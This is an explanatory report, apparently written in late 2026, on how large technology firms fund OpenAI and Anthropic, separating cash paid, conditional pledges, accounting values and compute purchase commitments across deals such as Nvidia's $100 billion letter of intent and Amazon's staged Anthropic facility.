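# Investments in leading AI developers by large technology firms: money paid, money promised and what each buys

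## Who funds the AI labs, and four sums that are often confused

Since 2019 Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, and have promised to invest more, often on conditions. In most of these deals, the technology firm gets shares in the AI company, or makes it a loan that later turns into shares, and the AI company agrees to buy computing capacity, usually from the same firm. Headlines tend to give one large number for the whole deal, which may be the cash already paid, the cash promised, the current value of the firm's shares, or the amount the AI company has agreed to spend on computing.

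An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, translate and converse on nearly any subject. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known labs that do not belong to a larger technology firm. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build models, so they compete with the labs they fund.

Large cloud providers fill data centres with networked computers and rent out the computing capacity. Customers use the machines over the internet, paying as they go or reserving capacity years ahead. The three largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. AWS had sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Nvidia mainly designs and sells AI chips, and the cloud providers are among its customers.

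### Why the labs need so much computing capacity

A general-purpose model consists of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the program responds to an input. Training is the search for good values for these numbers. The training program feeds the model some text, measures how well the model predicted what came next, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats the process with more text. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). That equals roughly 112 million novels, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection.

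General-purpose processors are poorly suited to the job, so labs link thousands of AI chips, which perform huge numbers of calculations at once. The chips must keep exchanging results, which requires special networks. The data centre also needs cooling and a great deal of electricity. Firms now often quote AI capacity in gigawatts; one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon announced in its results for the first quarter of 2026 that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts.

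The finished model also needs chips to compute each answer, a stage engineers call inference. A lab's inference bill grows with use, whereas a traditional software company can add a customer at almost no cost.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Labs spend this much because they expect more computation to yield better models. One cloud provider wrote in a document it gave the FTC that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". Cloud providers have a commercial interest in this view because they sell computing resources, but the labs' own spending suggests that the labs share it.

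Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the prospectus the company published before it sold shares to the public. A year later, that spending had fallen to 55% of revenue, or roughly $9 billion out of $16.3 billion, because revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had booked in advance.

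Most of this money seems to go into developing models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the same six months of 2026. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in research and development, which is hard to reconcile with Zinner's total because it is larger. The $5.6 billion that Forlini (2026) reports for the second quarter, in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, fits that total better. With either figure, development takes the larger share.

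OpenAI was further from covering its costs. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. These figures come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter that relays press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts.

### Why the sellers of computing capacity became investors

Labs raise money from many kinds of investor. Anthropic's backers include venture capital firms such as Spark Capital and Menlo Ventures, and sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Nolan, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, 2026). In November 2026 the company also raised a record $81.3 billion from its first sale of shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Among corporate investors, the firms that supply the labs' computing capacity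 stand out.

AI labs needed data centres long before they had the revenue to pay for them, and few companies can build at the necessary scale. Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, largely on AI data centres. In 2023 some AI developers reportedly waited months for servers with AI chips. The cloud providers also design their own chips, and as of January 2025 labs could use these only by renting them from the provider. A partnership could give a lab access to scarce servers and, as the FTC staff found, discounts that in some cases went well beyond certain publicly advertised ones.

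The main attraction for the cloud provider is that much of the money comes back. The FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships, and its staff found that the labs had to spend a large portion of each investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff call this "circular spending". It reduces the provider's risk, because the provider earns revenue from the lab even if the lab's shares later lose value. One provider noted that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the new capacity or use it internally.

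At least one of the companies has claimed publicly that it keeps the investment and the cloud contract separate, with a different team handling each. The internal documents make this hard to accept as a full account. In them, several companies appear to treat the two as linked, and one provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. The documents date from before October 2024 and the FTC removed many names, so they are better evidence of why these partnerships began than of why any particular firm signed again in 2026.

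Cloud providers also want the models themselves because their customers ask for them. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models. A provider can learn from its partner too, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" to developing leading models of its own. Elsewhere in the documents, a provider's executives agree that it makes no sense to pay for both a partner's models and a full in-house effort. Investors also gain if a lab's shares rise, and Amazon and Google have both gained this way.

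Nvidia was not part of the FTC's study, and its position differs because it mainly sells chips. Its big customers are becoming competitors. Amazon received 2.1 million AI chips in the year to March 2026, and more than half were Trainium chips, which Amazon designed itself. So Nvidia has a plausible motive to help fund labs that will keep using its hardware.

| Investor | AI lab | First investment |
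| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | July 2019 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 2023 |
| Google | Anthropic | 2023 |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | October 2024 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | late 2025 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | early 2026 |

The pairings between technology firms and AI labs have become less exclusive. Microsoft, for years OpenAI's only cloud provider, agreed in late 2025 to invest in Anthropic. Anthropic described Claude as the first leading model available on all three of the largest clouds in a statement on its May 2026 funding round, posted on the website of the Singaporean state investor GIC.

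### The four sums

The *paid-in amount* is the money that an investor has actually handed over for shares or notes.

An *unpaid commitment* is money that the investor has agreed to put in later, usually once the lab meets some condition. Announcements often add it to the paid-in amount and report the total as "up to" a given sum.

The *carrying value* is the dollar value of a holding in the investor's accounts. It can change without any payment. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its ordinary business for the second quarter, primarily from its investments in Anthropic. A rise in the estimated value of a holding counts as this kind of income, even though the investor receives no cash.

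A *purchase commitment* runs the other way. It is the lab's promise to buy computing capacity, often from the firm that invests in it.

An invented example shows how the four sums differ. A cloud firm announces that it will invest "up to $10 billion" in a lab. It pays $2 billion at signing. A year later, the firm values its stake at $6 billion in its accounts. The lab has also promised to buy $30 billion of cloud services from the firm over ten years.

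| Question | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| How much cash has the lab received from the firm? | $2 billion |
| How much more may it receive, if it meets the conditions? | up to $8 billion |
| What is the holding worth, according to the firm's accounts? | $6 billion |
| How much business has the lab promised the firm? | $30 billion over ten years |

The headline figure of $10 billion is not the answer to any of these questions, because it adds the $2 billion already paid to $8 billion that may never arrive. Adding up the other figures doesn't help either. The $6 billion is the current value of what the firm bought for $2 billion, so its gain on paper is $4 billion. Adding the $30 billion to the investment to make a "$40 billion partnership" would count some money twice, because the lab may use the firm's cash to pay the firm's bills. If the lab buys $3 billion of services a year, the $2 billion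 will have gone back to the firm after eight months.

Real announcements can cause the same confusion between money paid and money promised. The $40 billion in the headline of Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (April 2026) combines $10 billion of cash with $30 billion that Google may or may not invest. The FTC staff's table of "investment amounts" lists $13.75 billion for Microsoft and OpenAI, but most of that figure comes from a Microsoft filing about "total funding commitments of $13 billion". Microsoft had paid only $11.6 billion of the $13 billion by September 30, 2025, eight months after the FTC published its table, according to a later filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025). The amount paid had reached $11.9 billion by Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2026, according to *Microsoft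 po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, from the Polish trade site CentrumXP. The FTC's table also counts in full Google's agreement to invest "up to" $2 billion in Anthropic.

The proportions in the invented example are plausible. Nolan reports that, as of June 2026, Amazon had paid about $13 billion into Anthropic and might pay up to $20 billion more. Nolan also reports that Amazon's first-quarter accounts had shown the holding at $74.2 billion, and that Anthropic had committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud within a decade.

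### Notes, shares and valuations

The form of an investment affects both the value recorded on the investor's books and the power the investor gets. A *convertible note* is a loan that turns into shares on agreed terms, for instance when the lab next sells shares to other investors. Until then the investor is a lender, and the two sides can postpone agreeing on a share price. More than half of Amazon's $74.2 billion holding in Anthropic consisted of such notes.

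*Non-voting stock* gives its owner a share in the company's value but generally no vote on its affairs. Anthropic's non-voting stock is called Class N. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares carry the same rights as the Class A shares offered to the public, except for voting and conversion, and their holders are mainly "strategic business partners". If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares, with one vote each.

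A company's *pre-money valuation* is the value that it and its investors agree it has before new investment goes in. The *post-money valuation* is that figure plus the new money. Suppose the cloud firm in the example invested its $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $18 billion. The post-money valuation was then $20 billion, and the firm's stake, the percentage of the lab that it owns, was 10%. If other investors later agree to a pre-money valuation of $60 billion, that 10% is worth $6 billion. The stake has tripled in value without any action by the firm, because other investors were willing to pay a higher price for the lab's shares.

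For most of their history, the AI labs' valuations came from private funding rounds held months apart. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 19, 2026, so their market price now changes throughout each trading day.

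## How binding an announced investment is

An unpaid commitment can be anything from nearly as good as cash to hardly a promise at all, depending mostly on which documents the two companies have signed and what must still happen before the investor has to pay. Companies often announce an investment at the earliest stage, when either side can still withdraw. Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI turned out to be very loose. Microsoft's promise of $13 billion to OpenAI is much firmer, though Microsoft still had $1.1 billion left to pay in June 2026. The pledges that Nvidia and Microsoft made to Anthropic in November 2025 fall between these two.

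### From announcement to payment

A large investment often begins with a *letter of intent*, which sets out the deal the two sides hope to make. A few clauses may be binding, such as a promise to keep the talks confidential, but the amount, price and timetable generally are not. Either side can normally withdraw without owing the other anything.

If the talks go well, the two sides sign a *definitive agreement*, a contract that binds them both, subject to its stated conditions. It sets the price of the shares or the terms of the notes. An investor that changes its mind after signing breaks the contract, and the lab can sue.

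The conditions must be met before the investor has to pay, so if one fails, the investor can keep its money without breaking the contract. Some are routine. Competition authorities may need to clear the deal, and what the lab has told the investor about its finances must still be true. Others are business targets, such as opening a data centre. The lab may also be able to abandon the data centre and give up the payment tied to it.

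At the closing, the two sides exchange shares or notes for money. The cash usually moves the same day, but a contract can put off part of the price. In its December 2025 deal with the chip designer Groq, which was a technology licence and not an investment in a lab, Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed a fixed $4.0 billion more within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

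| Stage | What the investor can still refuse | What the lab can still refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter of intent | The whole investment | The money, and any purchases in the plan |
| Definitive agreement, conditions open | Payment, if a condition fails | Often the projects that would trigger payment |
| Conditions met | Nothing, without breaking the contract | Nothing, without breaking the contract |
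| Closing and cash | Later instalments, if their conditions fail | Often the projects that would trigger later instalments |

These are the usual positions, but individual contracts can differ. An investment paid in instalments can also be at several stages at once. For example, the lab may have received the first billion while the last depends on a building whose construction has not started.

The words "up to" add another uncertainty because they set a maximum but no minimum. The cloud firm in the earlier example had paid $2 billion of "up to $10 billion". Its contract might require it to pay the other $8 billion once the lab meets its targets, or it might let the firm choose each time whether to pay more. The two contracts would be worth very different amounts to the lab, but the press release could be the same for both.

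Reports to the US securities regulator are usually more useful than press releases, because companies word them with some care. In its reports, Microsoft distinguishes its "total funding commitments" to OpenAI from the part that "has been funded". Nvidia wrote in February 2026 that it was "finalizing" an agreement with OpenAI, which meant that the two companies did not yet have one.

### Nvidia and OpenAI: a letter of intent for $100 billion

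Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent on September 22, 2025. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. The companies expected the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI*). Even on that schedule, Nvidia would have had little to pay for about a year. If the companies had split the full $100 billion evenly across 10 gigawatts, OpenAI would have received $10 billion for each.

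The headline on Lichtenberg's article describes Nvidia as pouring in the money when neither side had yet signed a binding contract. The article itself mentions the letter of intent and the words "up to", but someone who saw only the headline would have wrongly thought Nvidia had already paid.

Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news, according to *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed* (Roytburg, 2025). Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, so the rise added more to its value than the $100 billion it proposed to invest. Shareholders were probably thinking much more about chip sales than about owning part of OpenAI. Analysts had estimated that the plan could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue, five times what it would invest.

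Nvidia was more cautious in its quarterly report that November, where it warned that there was "no assurance" that any investment would be "completed on expected terms, if at all". This is fairly weak evidence about OpenAI, because the warning also covered Nvidia's planned investments of $10 billion in Anthropic and $5 billion in the chipmaker Intel, and companies routinely include such warnings in their filings. But the results Nvidia published for the same quarter were much less cautious. They listed among the highlights a strategic partnership with OpenAI "to deploy at least 10 gigawatts" of Nvidia systems. Nvidia had announced such a partnership, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for a signed deal.

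On December 2, ten weeks after the announcement, someone at an investor conference in Arizona asked Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, how much of the 10 gigawatts was locked in. "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement," she answered. She also said that Nvidia's sales outlook, then roughly $500 billion of demand for its two newest generations of AI systems across 2025 and 2026, included nothing from the new agreement with OpenAI. This figure is separate from the analysts' $500 billion.

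Kress's remark about the outlook is better evidence than the standard warning in the filing. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, within the period the outlook covered, so timing alone doesn't explain why Nvidia left it out. The simplest explanation is that Nvidia did not count purchases that OpenAI had not yet contracted to make. OpenAI was using plenty of Nvidia hardware by then, but it got it through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Kress said that OpenAI "does want to go direct".

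Roytburg found no clear reason why the contract took so long, but found possible ones among the risks that Nvidia listed in its quarterly report. Customers need data centres, electricity and capital before they can use the chips, and Nvidia said that expanding the power supply takes many years. Nvidia also has to order memory and other components more than a year ahead, often under contracts that it cannot cancel. To be ready for OpenAI's 10 gigawatts, Nvidia would have had to commit to its suppliers while the letter of intent left OpenAI free to buy less, or later. By the summer of 2026, Nvidia's commitments for supply and capacity had reached $279 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*.

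Nvidia may also have had doubts about OpenAI. On January 30, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled after some people inside Nvidia questioned it. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had privately stressed that the agreement was non-binding, complained of a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business approach, and worried about competition. Wu and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*, relay the report along with Huang's replies over the following weekend. Huang called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense" and said of the $100 billion, "It was never a commitment." He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that sum, and that Nvidia would "invest one step at a time".

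Huang was legally correct, as far as outsiders can tell. A letter of intent leaves the investor free to invest less or nothing, and Nvidia had used that term from the first day. But his words are harder to reconcile with how Nvidia had promoted the plan, which Huang himself had called "the biggest AI infrastructure project in history". People who bought Nvidia shares in September because of the announcement could reasonably have expected a firmer commitment than an invitation to invest.

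OpenAI had also kept its freedom to set the pace. When reporters asked Huang whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, he replied that "it's up to OpenAI", because the infrastructure was OpenAI's. Under the September plan, Nvidia would have paid as OpenAI built, so slower building would have delayed the payments even with a signed contract.

Nvidia did go on to invest. Huang promised that the company would take part in OpenAI's funding round, in what might be "the largest investment we've ever made", as Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026), but he said it would come nowhere near $100 billion. On February 25, 2026, five months after the announcement, Nvidia disclosed that it was still "finalizing an investment and partnership agreement with OpenAI", and again gave no assurance that the deal would go through. Press reports put the investment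 that followed at $30 billion, less than a third of the September figure. The February disclosure came too early to confirm either that sum or its payment.

Nvidia spent $17.5 billion on shares and other securities of private companies in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, up from $1.5 billion a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). A $30 billion investment in OpenAI would exceed that total. The total covers every private company in which Nvidia invested, so the amount that reached any one AI lab that year was smaller, possibly much smaller. The $70 billion in Bloomberg's headline is a poor guide to investments in labs because it includes $40.6 billion of marketable securities, a category in which companies commonly hold bonds bought with spare cash.

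In August 2026, GfxSpeak reported that Nvidia had committed credit support to AI data centre projects, including up to $105 billion tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio. Credit support is generally a promise to cover someone else's payments if they fail to make them, so Nvidia may never pay anything. Under the September 2025 plan, which was for about $100 billion, Nvidia would have paid as OpenAI's building succeeded and received a stake in return. Adding the $105 billion to Nvidia's investments in OpenAI would therefore be a mistake, though the commitment does expose Nvidia to potentially large losses.

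By then Nvidia also had less reason to depend on a single lab. In its results for the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia (2026) said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", whereas several leading labs were now expanding at once. This may have made investing $100 billion in OpenAI less attractive, although Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that it has many customers.

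### The November 2025 pledges to Anthropic

On November 18, 2025, while the OpenAI contract was still unsigned, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Microsoft's Azure and work with Nvidia on future chips and model engineering. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports these terms.

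The announcement qualified the investors' sums with "up to" but not Anthropic's $30 billion purchase. Going by the announcement alone, Anthropic had made the more definite promise, and it was twice the most Anthropic could receive. Neither investor would necessarily get its own money back, since the $30 billion was for Azure alone. But Nvidia also stood to gain from the Azure contract, because the machines on which Anthropic would run Claude there contain Nvidia chips.

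The press was more sceptical than it had been in September. Fortune reported concerns about a "circular" business model and quoted the analyst Daniel Newman asking, "Is this demand real?" The same article reports that Nvidia invested $6.6 billion in OpenAI, but that appears to be the size of a whole funding round with many investors, not Nvidia's share.

Nvidia's warning that it might not complete its investments also applied to Anthropic, though that plan seems to have moved faster than the one with OpenAI. In its results for the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia listed "an investment and deep technology partnership with Anthropic" among its achievements, while describing the OpenAI agreement as unfinished. It said it had "announced" the Anthropic investment, which does not mean it had paid the money.

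It is harder to establish how much of the $15 billion has reached Anthropic than how much of Microsoft's promised investment has reached OpenAI. Nvidia spent $17.5 billion on private companies in the year to January 2026, which could include all, some or none of its $10 billion share. It has described the recipients as mainly early-stage startups, including AI model developers that buy its products.

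Microsoft's accounts give a better clue to how much new money it has invested. Microsoft uses a separate accounting method for OpenAI, but it carries many of its other private holdings at cost and adjusts the figure when a later share sale shows that the price has changed. The total for the holdings carried this way rose from $2.9 billion in June 2025 to $12.4 billion in June 2026, according to Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). Some of the $9.5 billion increase came from higher prices. Microsoft recorded about $4.4 billion of net unrealised gains that year on all the shares it still held. Subtracting those gains from the increase leaves roughly $5 billion, which is most likely new money.

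That equals Microsoft's maximum pledge to Anthropic, but the calculation is too rough to show that Microsoft has paid in full. The gains include those on listed shares, and the new money may have gone to several companies. The accounts do support the conclusion that Microsoft put billions of dollars into private companies other than OpenAI in the months around and after the announcement. Much of that money probably went to Anthropic.

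Anthropic's valuation has risen since the announcement, so any unpaid part of the two pledges may now be worth more to the investors than to Anthropic. An investor whose contract lets it buy its remaining shares at the older, lower price will want to pay as soon as it can, but it gets no bargain if the price follows the latest valuation.

### Microsoft's $13 billion commitment to OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually promised it a total of $13 billion. That commitment is firm, which Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI never was. Microsoft lists it as a commitment in its quarterly and annual reports to the securities regulator, and updates the amount paid every quarter.

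| Date | Paid-in amount | Still unpaid | Share paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 30, 2025 | $11.6 billion | $1.4 billion | 89% |
| December 31, 2025 | $11.7 billion | $1.3 billion | 90% |
| March 31, 2026 | $11.8 billion | $1.2 billion | 91% |
| June 30, 2026 | $11.9 billion | $1.1 billion | 92% |

The March figure comes from Microsoft's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q*, and the June figure from its annual report. Over these nine months Microsoft paid about $100 million a quarter. At that pace it would finish paying early in 2029, almost ten years after its first investment in OpenAI.

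A firm commitment can remain partly unpaid for so long because the contract may let the lab draw the money as it needs it, set payment dates, or attach the last payments to conditions the lab has not yet met. Delay also benefits the investor, which can use its cash in the meantime. Microsoft does not give the payment terms alongside the figures, but OpenAI has been receiving small and nearly equal amounts. This looks more like a schedule, or money that OpenAI draws as it uses something, than milestone payments, which tend to arrive as lump sums. Microsoft rounds the figures to the nearest $100 million, so the real payments may be less regular than they appear.

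Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI survived a large change in the partnership during the same period. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised itself and the two companies signed a new definitive agreement, which left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. Microsoft continued to make payments and to report the same $13 billion total. Five weeks after the signing, Kress told investors that Nvidia had no definitive agreement with OpenAI.

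#### Payment in cloud credits

An investor that rents out computers can pay partly in cloud credits, which are prepaid rights to use its machines. Microsoft, for example, could give OpenAI $100 million of Azure use instead of cash. The lab can train models with credits, but it cannot pay salaries with them or spend them at another cloud provider.

Credits also cost the investor less than their face value. If, for example, the investor spends 60 cents running its machines for each dollar it charges, $1 billion of credits costs it $600 million, while the lab gives up shares or takes on debt for the full $1 billion. Whether that is a bad deal for the lab depends on what it would otherwise have paid for the capacity and whether it could have found that capacity elsewhere.

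In its accounts, Microsoft describes the $11.9 billion for OpenAI as "funded" but does not divide it between cash and credits. The small, steady additions in the table could reflect gradual use of credits or a schedule of cash payments. The split may matter less than it appears, since the labs in the FTC's study had to spend much of the cash on the investor's cloud anyway.

#### How much attention the unpaid part gets

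The unpaid $1.1 billion is now small next to Microsoft's revenue from its dealings with OpenAI, which was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, or $1.1 billion about every 17 days. This may be why hardly anyone follows the paid-in figure, which appears in a note on accounting policies in Microsoft's reports. When Windows Central quoted the $11.6 billion in 2025, the article was mainly about the loss that the accounts implied for OpenAI.

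On its October 2025 results call, Microsoft told investors that it had "roughly 10Xed our investment" in OpenAI and that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The tenfold increase was in the estimated value of Microsoft's stake and did not change how much Microsoft still owed OpenAI.

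## Investments paid in stages when conditions are met

Microsoft has been paying the money it committed to OpenAI in small, regular amounts. Amazon and Google have promised OpenAI and Anthropic several times as much, and most of that money depends on conditions. Between February and April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic. The two firms paid $30 billion of this at the start and left $85 billion for later.

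### The parts of a staged investment

In a staged investment, the investor makes a first payment at signing or soon afterwards and gets shares or notes straight away. The contract sets out how the lab can get the rest. The investor may promise to buy a fixed number of additional shares when a particular event occurs, or it may open a *financing facility*, an agreed sum that the lab can draw in parts over time once certain conditions hold. Each part of the investment is an *instalment*, which company filings call a tranche.

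A facility works somewhat like a credit card whose limit starts at zero. The invented cloud firm from earlier had paid $2 billion and might invest up to $8 billion more. Suppose its contract raises the lab's limit by $2 billion each time a new data hall opens, up to four halls. After two openings, the lab can draw $4 billion. If it draws only $1 billion, the total paid rises to $3 billion, the lab can draw another $3 billion at any time, and the remaining $4 billion becomes available as the last two halls open. A newspaper could correctly describe the facility as $8 billion (the maximum), $4 billion (the current limit) or $1 billion (the amount drawn).

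Much depends on who controls whether the condition is met. A lab has a good deal of control over its own revenue. If the condition is the opening of a data hall that the investor is building, the investor could delay its payment by building slowly, though this would also delay the rent it receives. If the condition is approval by a competition authority, neither side has much control.

Contracts tend to base conditions on things people can count, such as working chips or audited revenue, because these leave little to argue about. Typically the lab sends a notice that a condition has been met, one of its officers certifies that the company's statements are true, and the investor pays within days or explains why it will not. If the two sides still disagree, a court decides.

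Most of these promises have an end date, which limits how long the investor must keep the money ready. A lab that reaches its target a month after that date may get nothing.

The price of the later shares can matter as much as the size of the payment. Suppose the lab in the example has 1 billion shares, worth $20 each after the first payment, and other investors are paying $60 a share when it meets the condition for a $3 billion instalment. If the contract uses the current price, the cloud firm gets 50 million new shares. If the contract fixed the price at $20, the firm gets 150 million shares worth about $9 billion, and most of its $6 billion gain comes at the expense of the lab's other shareholders. If the share price had instead fallen to $10, the fixed price would require the firm to pay $3 billion for shares worth half as much, giving it a reason to dispute whether the lab had met the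 condition.

### Amazon and Anthropic: $18 billion paid, up to $15 billion to come

Amazon's first $8 billion for Anthropic also came in stages. Amazon bought convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, according to its report for the first quarter of 2026. The later payments included $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion planned for the fourth, according to a summary of an earlier report by Game Industry Library (2025). Amazon kept to that timetable and paid the whole $8 billion, which is some reason to trust its later promises, though not a strong one, because the newer money depends on different conditions.

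In April 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic that day and up to $20 billion more in the future, "tied to certain commercial milestones". Including the earlier $8 billion, Amazon's total investment could reach $33 billion. Anthropic's own announcement gave the same sums but did not mention the milestones, so only the words "up to" suggested that the $20 billion was conditional.

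Amazon described the milestones more fully at the end of the month, in its first-quarter report. The $20 billion is a financing facility, and Anthropic could draw nothing from it on the day it opened. Money becomes available "as we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity", and Anthropic can then draw it at its own discretion. "We" here means Amazon, which releases the money by delivering capacity that Anthropic has agreed to rent. The press release called these "commercial milestones", which was accurate because the deliveries are part of a commercial contract. But it did not say which company had to meet them, and most readers would take the phrase to mean sales targets for Anthropic.

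This kind of facility makes sense because Anthropic's cloud bills and the amount it can draw both rise as new machines start running. If Amazon delivers late, Anthropic can draw less but should also have less to pay for. The arrangement works less well for Anthropic if it needs money for something else, such as salaries or another provider's chips, while Amazon's construction is behind schedule. Amazon, as the investor, sets the pace of the payments here, whereas OpenAI would have set it under Nvidia's plan.

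In the contracts it filed with its prospectus, Anthropic blacked out the amount of capacity that releases each part of Amazon's funding (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic said in April that it expected nearly one gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips to come online by the end of 2026, and the whole agreement covers up to five gigawatts. If the staged funding were spread evenly across all five, each gigawatt would release $4 billion, but the real steps could be quite different.

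Amazon also got an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future sales of shares. Whatever it spends under the option reduces the facility by the same amount, so the option cannot raise the $33 billion maximum. It does give Amazon a way to buy shares without waiting for Anthropic to draw. Amazon seems to have used the option in full within weeks, when Anthropic sold its Series H shares. (Labs letter their funding rounds in order, so Series H came after Series G.)

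The ledger at June 30, 2026 draws on Amazon's second-quarter report, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The preferred stock in the ledger is a class of shares whose owners usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails or is sold.

| Entry | Period | What Amazon gets | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
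| First investments | Q3 2023 to Q4 2025 | Convertible notes | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Series G | Q2 2026 | Non-voting preferred stock | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| Series H | Q2 2026 | Non-voting preferred stock | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| Left on the facility | Not yet drawn | Notes, or common stock after a listing | Up to $15 billion | Up to $33 billion |

Amazon had therefore paid a little over half of the announced total. Nolan's lower figure of about $13 billion, from earlier that June, leaves out the Series H purchase. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* also took the $10 billion for the quarter from Amazon's report, and said that companies typically disclose such purchases in routine filings rather than announcing them separately. The promise of up to $25 billion was announced in a press release, so it will have reached many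 more people than the record of what Amazon paid.

EconoTimes reports Amazon's statement that $15 billion was still "available" under the facility. This means that $15 billion of the original $20 billion remained, but Anthropic could draw only the part that Amazon's deliveries had released by then.

The facility expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", which includes an initial public offering. Anthropic's November 2026 listing puts the end date around May 2029. Since the listing, Anthropic must issue Amazon common stock instead of convertible notes for any money it draws. It may decide not to draw at all, because each draw dilutes the other shareholders and Anthropic now has the money from its listing. Amazon could therefore deliver every chip on time and still pay much less than $33 billion.

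In its third-quarter accounts, Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on September 30, with $146.2 billion in notes and $92.5 billion in preferred stock, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is about 13 times the $18 billion Amazon had paid by June, and almost all of the difference comes from the rise in Anthropic's estimated value. These figures are little help in working out whether Anthropic drew on the facility over the summer. A draw would have created new convertible notes, but an extra billion dollars would be hard to spot in a $146.2 billion total that moves with Anthropic's valuation. The June figure of $18 billion is still the firmest one for cash paid.

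### Google and Anthropic: money that can depend on revenue

Like Amazon, Google agreed to pay part of its investment at once and a larger part later, committing $10 billion immediately in April 2026 and another $30 billion contingent on milestones (Fortune, 2026). According to Rijo, Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets under the contracts attached to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26, but Anthropic blacked out the targets. The word "can" suggests that Google could also pay without insisting on them.

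A revenue target protects the investor more than the lab. Google would put in more money only if Anthropic's sales were growing, when other investors would probably be willing to invest too. If sales disappointed, Anthropic could lose Google's instalment just when it was short of income. Amazon's condition is less risky for Anthropic in this respect, because Amazon can still deliver capacity, and so release the money, when Anthropic's sales are weak.

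Anthropic said in April 2026 that its run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. If the two companies based the early targets on ordinary growth, Anthropic has probably met some of them. But they negotiated during this surge and may have set the targets much higher.

#### The option to buy at the listing price

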